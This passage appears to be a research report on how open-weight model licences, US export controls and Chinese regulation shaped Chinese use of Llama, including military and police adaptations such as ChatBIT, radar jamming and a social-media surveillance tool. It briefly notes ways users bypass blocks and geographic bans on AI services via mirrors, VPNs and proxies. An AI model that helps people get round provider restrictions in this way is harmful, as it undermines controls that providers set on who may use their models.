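Meta also relaxed its rules on distillation. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbid using the models' outputs to train other models. From Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta allows this, but a developer who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps this naming rule.

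Meta's licence requires the name of any model built on Llama to begin with "Llama", but developers do not always follow this rule. Stanford HAI notes that DeepSeek's R1 release of January 2025 included smaller models built on Llama 3 and trained to imitate R1. DeepSeek named one of them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which credits Llama but does not begin with the word. Meta does not appear to have objected.

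None of these terms singles out China. Meta's policies for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 withhold the image-handling models from people and companies based in the European Union, but a company in China could license them.

### More permissive licences

Chinese users who disliked Meta's terms had an alternative by September 2023, when the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0. This standard software licence permits use, modification and sale for any purpose. Users who pass the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence sets no size limit and does not mention military use.

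OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence in August 2025. It added a usage policy that requires little more than obeying applicable law. A Chinese military institute that runs gpt-oss is therefore probably not breaking any rules.

The terms Google published with its first Gemma models in February 2024 allow commercial use by companies of any size, but anyone who redistributes Gemma must pass on Google's list of prohibited uses. Google also counts a model trained to imitate Gemma's outputs as a derivative, subject to the same terms.

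| Model | Commercial use | Military use | Training other models on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Llama 3 | Up to 700 million users | Banned | Banned |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Up to 700 million users | Banned | Allowed, with "Llama" in the name |
| Gemma (2024 terms) | Allowed | No specific ban | Allowed, under Google's terms |
| Mistral 7B, gpt-oss | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Meta now uses both a standard open-source licence and its own licence. It released a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a new Muse Model License for a much larger model. The licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free.

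By then Chinese developers had less reason to care about Meta's terms. Alibaba had released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Stanford HAI notes that both companies had put more restrictions on some of their earlier models.

### What a breach can lead to

Under the Llama 2 licence, Meta may terminate the agreement with a user who breaks it, and the user must then delete the model. California courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. A lawsuit there is a real threat to a company such as ByteDance, which has American offices and revenue. A small firm with no assets outside China could ignore the suit, and Meta would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce any judgment.

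Chinese courts sometimes enforce American judgments, although the two countries have no treaty on the matter. In 2017, a court in Wuhan enforced a California money judgment because American courts had enforced Chinese ones. Chinese courts can refuse if enforcement would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest, and they seem very unlikely to enforce a judgment against the army.

Meta could also claim in China that a user had infringed its rights in the weights. Chinese courts have enforced open-source software licences, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because an automated process produces them. Competition law may offer more protection. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling against a company that had copied the structure and parameters of an AI cartoon filter from Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app. The court treated the copying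 as unfair competition. Both sides in that case were Chinese, and the owner had not published its model, so the ruling is weak evidence of how Meta would fare.

Meta does not appear to have sued any Chinese user of Llama. It would first have to learn of a breach of the licence, most likely from a research paper or product announcement.

### The exclusion for published technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which American goods and technologies need a licence for export. Its regulations do not apply to published technology or software. Under section 734.7, technology or software is published when it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a public website.

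It is doubtful whether the first Llama met that definition, because Meta chose who received it. This made no practical difference to most Chinese universities, because no American export control targeted model weights in 2023. Later open-weight models, which anyone may pass on, fit the definition much better.

The exclusion applies even to organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American technology. BIS added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, so the company now needs a licence to buy even ordinary American electronics, but it can download gpt-oss without one. However, a separate rule forbids Americans to support Chinese military-intelligence users. An American engineer who helped such a unit fine-tune Llama could therefore break the law, even though the download was legal.

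### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration introduced what the law firm Steptoe describes as the first export controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. Applicants outside a group of allied countries could expect a refusal, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. BIS chose to control weights because architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer.

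The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that fine-tuning counted towards this total. Published models were exempt at any size. ArentFox Schiff adds that the exemption also covered models derived from open weights, except some that a company had trained further.

Even without the exemption, the rule would not have covered any Llama model available at the time. Meta trained the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

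6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

or less than two fifths of the threshold. The newer Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. It would have to train on about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, 11 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3, although reinforcement learning could add to the total.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS said it would not enforce the rule while it worked on rescinding and replacing it, so the controls on weights never took practical effect.

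### Attempts to go further

Two bills in Congress could have affected open models. One was the ENFORCE Act, which Representative Michael McCaul introduced in May 2024 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 43 votes to 3. It would have given the Commerce Department explicit power to control exports of AI systems that threaten national security, such as those that make it much easier to build biological weapons.

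Open weights were part of the reason for the bill. American law limits the president's power to block the export of "information or informational materials", a protection Congress wrote with books and films in mind. A developer could argue that this protection covers published weights, and the bill aimed to remove that obstacle. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended.

Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, was much broader. It would have banned exporting AI technology to China and importing Chinese AI technology, regardless of how capable or dangerous a model was. Hawley introduced it days after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors, and public discussion centred on whether Americans could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek's models. The export ban could have been just as disruptive, because a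 developer that posts weights publicly cannot easily keep people in China from downloading them. Meta might have had to stop publishing Llama altogether. This bill has not become law either.

Any such law would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s the US government tried to use export rules to stop a mathematician from publishing encryption software, and a federal appeals court treated his source code as protected speech. Judges might not see weights the same way, since people can read source code but not billions of numbers.

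Under President Biden, NTIA's 2024 report advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict them for the time being. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish more of them.

By the summer of 2026 the pressure had shifted towards Chinese companies. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". Listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips, but the company could still download American open-weight models under the exclusion for published technology. Treasury sanctions could go further, because they restrict dealings with a company as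 well as exports to it.

Uren also cites a source close to the administration who told the news site Axios that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The US government had not adopted such a ban by mid-October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open for anyone to download. The Chinese government was reportedly considering export limits that would restrict foreigners' access to Chinese weights.

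### Hugging Face and its mirrors

Users in mainland China began having trouble reaching Hugging Face in 2023, and by that autumn they needed a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location, to open the site. The Chinese government gave no public explanation. Hugging Face hosts datasets and chatbots as well as models, any of which could contain material that the censors forbid.

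The block on Hugging Face is easy to get around. Volunteers run a copy of the site called HF-Mirror, and users can make Hugging Face's own software download from it by changing one setting. For models that require an application, such as Llama, the volunteers ask users to get approval on the original site first. Alibaba's ModelScope, which opened in November 2022, works much like Hugging Face and carries copies of many foreign models, including Llama.

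Meta's licence allows such copies if the distributor includes the agreement and a copyright notice. Alibaba's cloud division announced support for Llama 2 within days of its release, but the company was probably above the licence's 700-million-user limit, in which case it would have needed Meta's permission. Neither company seems to have said whether Meta gave it.

A Llama model with 13 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. One person with a VPN can therefore supply a whole laboratory, even one whose computers have no internet connection. The block on Hugging Face has probably inconvenienced students and hobbyists more than companies or military institutes. Chinese labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, still publish their models there.

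### China's registration rule

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

Providers of public AI services must use data and foundation models "from lawful sources". If a service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Providers that break the rules can receive a warning and, in serious cases, an order to suspend the service.

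In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published TC260-003, a technical document that explains how to pass the assessment. It requires a provider that bases its service on another company's foundation model to use one that is registered with the authorities. A draft from October 2023 had barred all unregistered foundation models, which would have created a problem for companies trying to register their own. The document is not a law, but companies have to assess themselves against it when they apply. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

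The regulator's public lists consist of services from companies in China, and Llama is not among them. Meta would have had little reason to apply, since it offers no chatbot there and would have had to make its model comply with Chinese censorship.

TC260-003 also requires providers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first of which concern threats to the state and the socialist system. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, some of them on Chinese politics and history. Inspectors also sample at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% must be acceptable.

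### The start-up and the military institute

Suppose that a Chinese start-up with a few thousand users wants to launch a public chatbot in mid-2024 using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. American export law does not prevent this. The start-up can get the weights from ModelScope, and it is far below Meta's user limit. It only has to state that the product is built with Llama and follow the use policy.

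Llama is another company's foundation model and is not registered with the Cyberspace Administration, so the start-up can't simply put its own interface on it. It could adapt the model and try to register the result as its own, but a lightly fine-tuned version would still plainly be based on Meta's model. Continued pretraining on a large amount of Chinese text would strengthen its case, though TC260-003 does not specify how much training is enough to make the model the start-up's own. The start-up would also have trouble vouching for Llama's original training data, because Meta has never published it.

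A developer could hide its model's origin, as critics had accused 01.AI of doing. That would mislead the regulator and break Meta's attribution rule, and anyone with access to the weights could compare them with Llama's. It is unclear how many developers took that risk.

The obvious solution is to use a registered Chinese model such as Qwen. A service that calls a registered model over the internet needs only a simpler registration with the local authorities. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services in full, and local offices had registered another 105 applications that used them. The start-up could also keep Llama and sell only to customers abroad or to businesses for internal use, since the Interim Measures cover neither.

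A military institute that runs the same Llama model on its own network faces far fewer obstacles. The Interim Measures do not apply because the institute offers no service to the public, so it needs neither registration nor a test of how the model answers political questions. American export law does not prevent the download, even if the institute is on the Entity List. Of these rules, only Meta's use policy forbids the project, and Meta has no practical way to enforce it against the Chinese army. If the institute used Mistral 7B instead, it would not break the model's licence.

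The rules therefore gave commercial developers in China a reason, unrelated to quality, to prefer domestic models from 2024 onwards. They gave military researchers no comparable reason, even though American officials worry more about military use.

### Closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse customers access to their closed models, and both exclude China. OpenAI's list of supported countries and territories leaves out mainland China and Hong Kong. OpenAI enforced this unevenly at first, but in June 2024 it warned developers in unsupported places that it would block their access from 9 July. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, said its offer to eligible Chinese business customers had not changed.

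A ban based on location does not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic closed this gap in its own terms by refusing service to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. Anthropic argued that such companies could face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use its models to advance their own AI development through distillation.

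Some users get around these bans through proxy services that hide where a request comes from, but the provider may detect them and close their accounts. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore whose Claude account is closed can still download gpt-oss.

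## Military and police researchers adapt Llama, 2023 to mid-2025

Meta cannot see who runs its open-weight models, so most of what outsiders know about their use by China's military and police comes from papers and patent applications that Chinese researchers published. The best-known paper describes ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence, and appeared in a Chinese journal in June 2024. Few people abroad seem to have noticed it until 1 November, when Reuters reported on it in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The same day, the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, published *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), which describes several similar projects.

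| Made public | Who | Model | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Beijing Institute of Technology, Academy of Military Science, Minzu University | Llama 13B | Answering questions on military matters | 1.6 to 3.2 points above Vicuna-13B on text-overlap scores |
| June and August 2024 | Police researchers, including some writing about Yueqing | Llama | Summarising and sorting police reports | Under study |
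| August 2024 | An institute of NORINCO | Llama 2 70B | Controlling simulated forces | Exploratory |
| October 2024 | AVIC | Llama 2 | Jamming radar in a simulation | Reward up 25–31% |
| February 2025 | Unidentified operators, probably in China | Llama 3.1 8B | Monitoring social media | Unverified sales claims |

### ChatBIT

Two of the six researchers behind ChatBIT work for the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Geng Guotong is at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei is at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists three others, including the first author, at the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT) and one at Minzu University. Cheung credits the model to the academy, but BIT's researchers probably led the work, and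 the university's initials seem to have given ChatBIT its name. The Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a civilian body, funded the work.

The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which analysts produce from public material such as news reports and social media. General-purpose language models often invent facts, so the researchers considered them too unreliable to use directly. They collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and fine-tuned Llama 13B on them. Cheung cites their paper when he explains LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less computing power. The citation suggests that they used it.

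Zhang and colleagues then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general assistant also built on Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on the BLEU measure, and 3.2, 2.3 and 1.6 points higher on three versions of another measure, ROUGE. They concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but neither measure assesses whether an answer is true.

BLEU was invented to grade machine translation. It compares a model's answer with a reference answer, usually one that a person has written:

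BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same for runs of two, three and four words. BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE was designed for summaries and originally measured the share of the reference that the answer reproduces. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. People usually multiply these scores by 100.

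Suppose the reference answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres". The table scores two possible answers against it.

| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The missile has a range of 3,000 kilometres" | 70.7 | 87.5 | 71.4 |
| "It can hit targets 300 km away" | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |

The wrong answer scores far higher because it copies the wording, although an analyst who relied on it would be wrong by a factor of ten. Real tests average over many questions, so the scores are rarely this misleading. But a model trained on dialogues like those in the test will also pick up their usual phrasing and length, which alone could explain a lead of two or three points.

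Vicuna was also easy to beat. Its developers had fine-tuned it on about 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT, without any military focus. Alibaba's Qwen-14B, available since September 2023, would have been harder to beat, since it scored more than twice as high as Llama 13B on C-Eval, an exam-style test in Chinese.

The researchers also gave example answers. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave an incorrect reply. ChatBIT also gave the more thorough explanation of how a weapon's contribution to combat power relates to combat effectiveness. These examples don't show how often ChatBIT is wrong, and an analyst could have found the first answer on the laboratory's website. A better test would have counted factual errors over several hundred questions, or measured whether analysts worked faster and more accurately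 with the model.

### Two errors in the coverage

Zhang and colleagues almost certainly used the first Llama, not Llama 2. They call their base model LLaMA-13B, and Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security firm Recorded Future, also calls it Llama 13B. Pomfret and Pang wrote that the team used "Llama 2 13B", which they said Meta had released in February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. Cheung also links the model to Llama 2, but he cites the paper on the first Llama and gives its training data as one trillion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion.

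The military ban that Reuters quoted comes from the policy for Llama 2, not from the first Llama's noncommercial licence, so the legal argument depends on which version was used. Llama and Vicuna both date from early 2023, and a team that started after Llama 2 came out in July would probably have chosen it instead, so ChatBIT may have been about a year old when the paper appeared.

The other error concerns ChatBIT's performance, which a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* put at around 90% of GPT-4's. Pomfret and Pang had written only that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, and Cheung makes clear that the figure refers to Vicuna.

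In March 2023, Vicuna's developers reported that it reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, which then normally ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4. They used GPT-4 only to grade the answers to 80 questions, and they described the evaluation as unscientific. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ChatBIT with GPT-4.

### What ChatBIT inherited from Meta

Meta used about 7.8 × 10²² operations to train Llama 13B on a trillion tokens. If the military dialogues averaged 500 tokens, there were 50 million tokens in all, and one pass through them took about

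6 × 13 billion × 50 million ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸

operations. Meta had therefore done about 20,000 times as much computation as the ChatBIT team. The average length is a guess, and the team may have gone through the data more than once. With dialogues twice as long and three passes, Meta's share would still be more than 3,000 times as large.

One training pass over the dialogues would take about seven hours on a single GPU at the speed Meta's engineers achieved, and would cost less than $15 at $1 to $2 per GPU-hour. Training Llama 13B from scratch took Meta about 135,000 GPU-hours. The researchers must have spent far more on collecting the dialogues and on salaries than on computing.

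Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens that go into most models, and questioned what new capabilities the team could have achieved. She was right about the proportions, but small datasets are normal in fine-tuning, and Stanford's Alpaca used only about half as many examples. The proportions also mean that nearly all of ChatBIT's general ability came from Meta's model.

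That ability was modest in Chinese, since the original Llama 13B scored only slightly better than guessing on C-Eval. To make Chinese Alpaca, Cui and colleagues continued pretraining and used at least 20 times as many examples as the ChatBIT team had dialogues, but gained only about seven points. ChatBIT probably handled unfamiliar questions badly, unless Zhang and colleagues started from a version already adapted to Chinese.

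### Radar jamming and simulated forces

Researchers at AVIC, the state-owned aircraft conglomerate, used Llama 2 to help software learn to jam enemy radar. Aircraft can defend themselves this way, for instance by making false targets appear on the radar screen. The researchers combined Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions in a simulation and receives points, known as reward, for good ones. In Cheung's description, Llama 2 picked the general settings for disrupting the radar, and the agents adjusted them as the opponent reacted. In one simulation, this raised the reward by 25–31%, and the agents took fewer useless actions.

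The percentage is difficult to interpret because the designers of a simulation decide what earns points and how many. Suppose an agent's score rises from 100 to 128, an increase of 28%. If the designers had also given every agent 100 points for taking part, the same behaviour would have raised the score from 200 to 228, an increase of only 14%. The result is evidence that the combination worked better than the agents alone in this simulation, but it does not mean that a quarter more jamming attempts would succeed against a real radar.

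Chen appears to describe the same study in *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI*, written for the South China Morning Post. He named the institutions as AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which designed the J-20 stealth fighter, and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. He reported that the system also outperformed experienced human experts, and that this was the first publicly disclosed research to apply a large language model directly to weapons. According to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, the system can change its tactics up to ten times per second, and the project is still in testing.

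It is unclear whether the aircraft itself would need a language model. The paper's title and the passage Reuters quotes both refer to training jamming strategies, so the agents could have learned with Llama's help on the ground and then flown without it. The Decoder, however, describes a system that translates the language model's decisions directly into commands for the jammer.

The Decoder also writes that the training data included classified combat logs, weapons inventories and military manuals, mostly in Chinese. If so, the engineers had a practical reason to choose an open-weight model, since they could keep secret documents off a foreign company's servers.

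Cheung describes an August 2024 conference paper in which researchers at an institute of NORINCO, the state-owned arms manufacturer, proposed using Llama 2 in military exercises. These exercises often include computer-generated forces, meaning soldiers and vehicles that software controls. The forces usually follow fixed rules, so people who train against them can learn to predict what they will do. Under the proposal, the language model would read the situation on the simulated battlefield, make decisions that fit the mission and write varied behaviour scripts for individual units, so the forces could respond to terrain and enemy movements less predictably.

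One of the paper's diagrams shows a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta used about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train that model, nearly 11 times as many as it used for the model behind ChatBIT. NORINCO's researchers therefore had the most to gain from using an existing model instead of training their own, but Cheung reports no test of whether the simulated forces behaved more realistically.

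### Police reports in Yueqing

Chinese police researchers were interested in Llama mainly for cutting paperwork. Cheung discusses two articles from 2024, one about the police force of Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang Province. A Llama-based model could extract important details from reports, summarise incidents and classify them, giving officers more time for emergencies. The researchers also wanted to analyse social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records together to predict where police would be needed.

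Accounts differ on how far this work had got. Pomfret and Pang write that one of the articles described how Llama "had been used" for intelligence policing. Cheung writes in a heading that Llama-based models were "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but in his text he says that the benefits are theoretical and that the methods are still under study in places such as Yueqing. He gives no figures on accuracy or time saved. A small language model can easily handle the summarising tasks, so a local trial would not be surprising. Prediction is much harder, and neither account indicates that it worked.

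### The "Peer Review" accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a case that looks more like an attempt to sell a product. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and judged that they were likely Chinese, partly because the users wrote in Chinese and kept to mainland business hours. It named the group "Peer Review" because the users were promoting and reviewing surveillance tools.

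The users had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the program collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and looked for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join protests about human rights in China. They also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who were monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify any of this.

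One account asked ChatGPT to debug code that seemed to belong to the same program. The model specified most often in the code for analysis and writing was "llama3.1:8b", used through Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's own computer. The name refers to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. Compressed to four bits per weight, the model takes up about four gigabytes, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. The code apparently used Meta's model without further fine-tuning.

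OpenAI did not see whether anyone had deployed the code. It learned of the program only because the developers used ChatGPT to debug it. OpenAI asked for input from the operators of any open-weight models involved, but people who use Ollama operate the models themselves.

The case is good evidence that someone built, or was building, a surveillance tool around Llama. The evidence of a link to the Chinese state comes mostly from the sales pitches, whose writers had an obvious reason to claim government customers. OpenAI does not name a company or agency behind the accounts.

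### Patents and tenders

Haver examined a wider range of material for Recorded Future in June 2025, including patent applications, procurement records and contractors' websites. She judged it "very likely" that the PLA and the defence industry had used both foreign and domestic models to build intelligence tools. The phrase means a probability of 80% to 95% in the US intelligence standard that Recorded Future follows.

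The table shows four of the patent applications she discusses.

| Filed | Applicant | Purpose | Open-weight models mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Academy of Military Science, Systems Engineering Institute | Summarising public information | Llama, Llama 2, ChatGLM-6B, Qwen-VL |
| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite images | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B |
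| October 2024 | Ordnance Science and Research Academy (NORINCO) | Supporting all stages of intelligence work | ChatGLM |
| December 2024 | Academy of Military Science, Information Research Center | Writing Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan |

A patent application that mentions a model doesn't prove that the applicant used it. The Systems Engineering Institute also listed Google DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which Google never released, so part of its list must be a survey of the field or an attempt to make the patent cover as many models as possible. The National University of Defense Technology's application is stronger evidence, because it refers repeatedly to two specific small models. It describes a system that lets a user ask in ordinary language for information about a target, then works out which satellite data it needs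 and how to process them.

Geng Guotong, one of the researchers behind ChatBIT, is the first inventor named on the December application. It still mentions Llama, but alongside three Chinese models and BLOOM, an open-weight model from the international research project BigScience. According to the application, general models lack the understanding and judgment that military intelligence requires. ChatBIT was meant to solve much the same problem.

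NORINCO's ordnance academy chose a Chinese model two months after researchers elsewhere in the company presented their work with Llama 2. In its patent application, the academy proposes fine-tuning a military version of ChatGLM, from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, on material from public sources, informants, intercepted signals, satellite images and technical reports. The model is meant to help with every stage from planning what to collect to evaluating the finished intelligence. China's patent office granted the patent in May 2025, but an applicant does not have to show that such a system works in practice.

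Cheung calls Llama a "preferred" model for Chinese military and security uses, but the patents do not support this, since Chinese models appear in three of the four patent applications in the table. Neither he nor Haver gives a count of how often researchers chose Llama over the alternatives.

Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, but only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work. One was for collecting and analysing internet data, another for early warning of infectious diseases, and the third for processing scientific and technical documents. She also found 15 possible cases with too little detail to be sure. She does not describe Llama as a requirement in any of the three tenders.

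The tender for document processing asked for an "OpenAI interface", a term developers commonly use for the request format that OpenAI designed for its own service. Many programs that run open-weight models, including Ollama, accept requests in this format. Haver takes the phrase as a sign that the buyer probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but the buyer may have wanted only compatible software.

### Signs of deployment

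Cheung writes that experts at the Academy of Military Science consider ChatBIT ready to answer questions, analyse situations and support operations. Pomfret and Pang quote the paper's statement that strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions "will be explored" after further technical work, and note that the researchers did not say whether the model was in service. The AVIC system was still in testing, and the NORINCO paper is a proposal. As these accounts describe them, none of the military papers shows that a PLA unit was using a Llama-based tool.

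The clearest sign of a Llama-based product for the army comes from DataExa, a contractor in Xiamen whose customers reportedly include PLA theatre commands and NORINCO. DataExa sells Tianji, which it calls China's first military large model. In October 2023 it said that it had developed Tianji on a platform that integrates ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM. Haver thinks DataExa probably used several of these models, but a company video from November 2023 shows ChatGLM running the intelligence chatbot. Llama's role in Tianji, if any, is unknown. Haver also warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

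Some PLA researchers advised caution. *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control* (2024), which Haver attributes to researchers at the Academy of Military Science, says that such technology could greatly improve intelligence but have catastrophic consequences if commanders relied on it. In November 2023, other researchers at the academy had recommended introducing generative AI gradually and keeping people involved. They pointed out that a specialised model would need to learn from secret material, which is difficult to use in training.

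The lack of evidence for deployment is only weak evidence against it, because armies do not normally announce which software their intelligence analysts use. However, the ChatBIT team published in an open journal, which suggests that its members did not regard the model as especially sensitive. The public record shows that military researchers had Llama, knew how to adapt it and wanted to use it for intelligence. Haver concludes that it is unclear how far the PLA will integrate generative AI into intelligence work. By the time she wrote, PLA purchasing records mentioned DeepSeek far more often than other Chinese models such as Qwen.

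### Meta's response

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also dismissed the base model as a single, outdated version of Llama. According to PhoneArena's *Meta's Llama AI model turned into a military tool in China*, the company also pointed to China's own heavy investment in AI.

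ChatBIT's base model was 20 months old by then, so "outdated" was a fair description of it, but the word fits the other cases less well. AVIC and NORINCO used Llama 2, and the code from the "Peer Review" accounts referred to a model that Meta had released less than a year before OpenAI's report. Chinese developers were evidently adopting new versions of Llama quickly.

Meta's argument that Llama made little difference is harder to judge. Llama supplied almost all the computation behind ChatBIT, but by late 2023 the same researchers could have started from Qwen, Baichuan or Yi, which were all better at Chinese. *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, suggests by its title that some people in Washington shared Meta's lack of concern. Cheung disagreed, calling Meta's restrictions "paper tigers" and arguing that open-weight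 models need stronger oversight.

Three days after the Reuters article, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this a major change in Meta's policy on military applications. The news about ChatBIT probably did not cause the change, since Meta's partnerships with government contractors must have taken longer than three days to arrange. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that the US Department of Defense had looked into similar uses of open models.

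## Chinese labs move to their own base models, 2024 to 2026

Llama 3.1 405B was the strongest open-weight model when Meta released it in July 2024, but DeepSeek V3 overtook it five months later. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, averaged results on four benchmarks and found that Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o scored 95.5. Chinese labs have led the open-weight rankings for most of the time since.

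Academic researchers in China still use Western open-weight models, and many Chinese systems that process images or sound contain a Western encoder.

### Qwen2.5

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It trained the models on up to 18 trillion tokens, six times as many as it used for Qwen-14B a year earlier. In Alibaba's own tests, the largest base model scored 86.1 on MMLU, an English-language test of general knowledge, compared with 79.5 for Meta's Llama 3 70B and 85.2 for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

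Qwen2.5 removed most of the reasons for adapting Llama. Cui and colleagues had spent much of their effort in 2023 teaching Llama to read and write Chinese, but a developer who started from Qwen2.5 could go straight to fine-tuning. Alibaba also published five of the seven sizes under Apache 2.0, so most users did not have to comply with Meta's licence terms.

Alibaba's models had replaced Llama in their users' projects, but the design of Qwen2.5 was still close to Llama's. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B both have 80 layers of width 8,192 and 64 attention heads that share eight sets of keys and values. Alibaba kept the biases it had added in 2023 and a vocabulary larger than Llama's. It also used its own earlier models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to write some of the training data.

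### What DeepSeek changed in the design

DeepSeek moved further from Llama's design. Its first language model had largely followed that design, but DeepSeek V2, released in May 2024, used a new form of attention and a different kind of layer. DeepSeek V3 kept both.

The new form of attention saves memory. While a model generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. DeepSeek V3 has 128 attention heads that work with 128 numbers each. In the original attention design, each layer would have to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed list c and reconstructs the keys k and values v from it:

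c = W₁h

k = W₂c, v = W₃c

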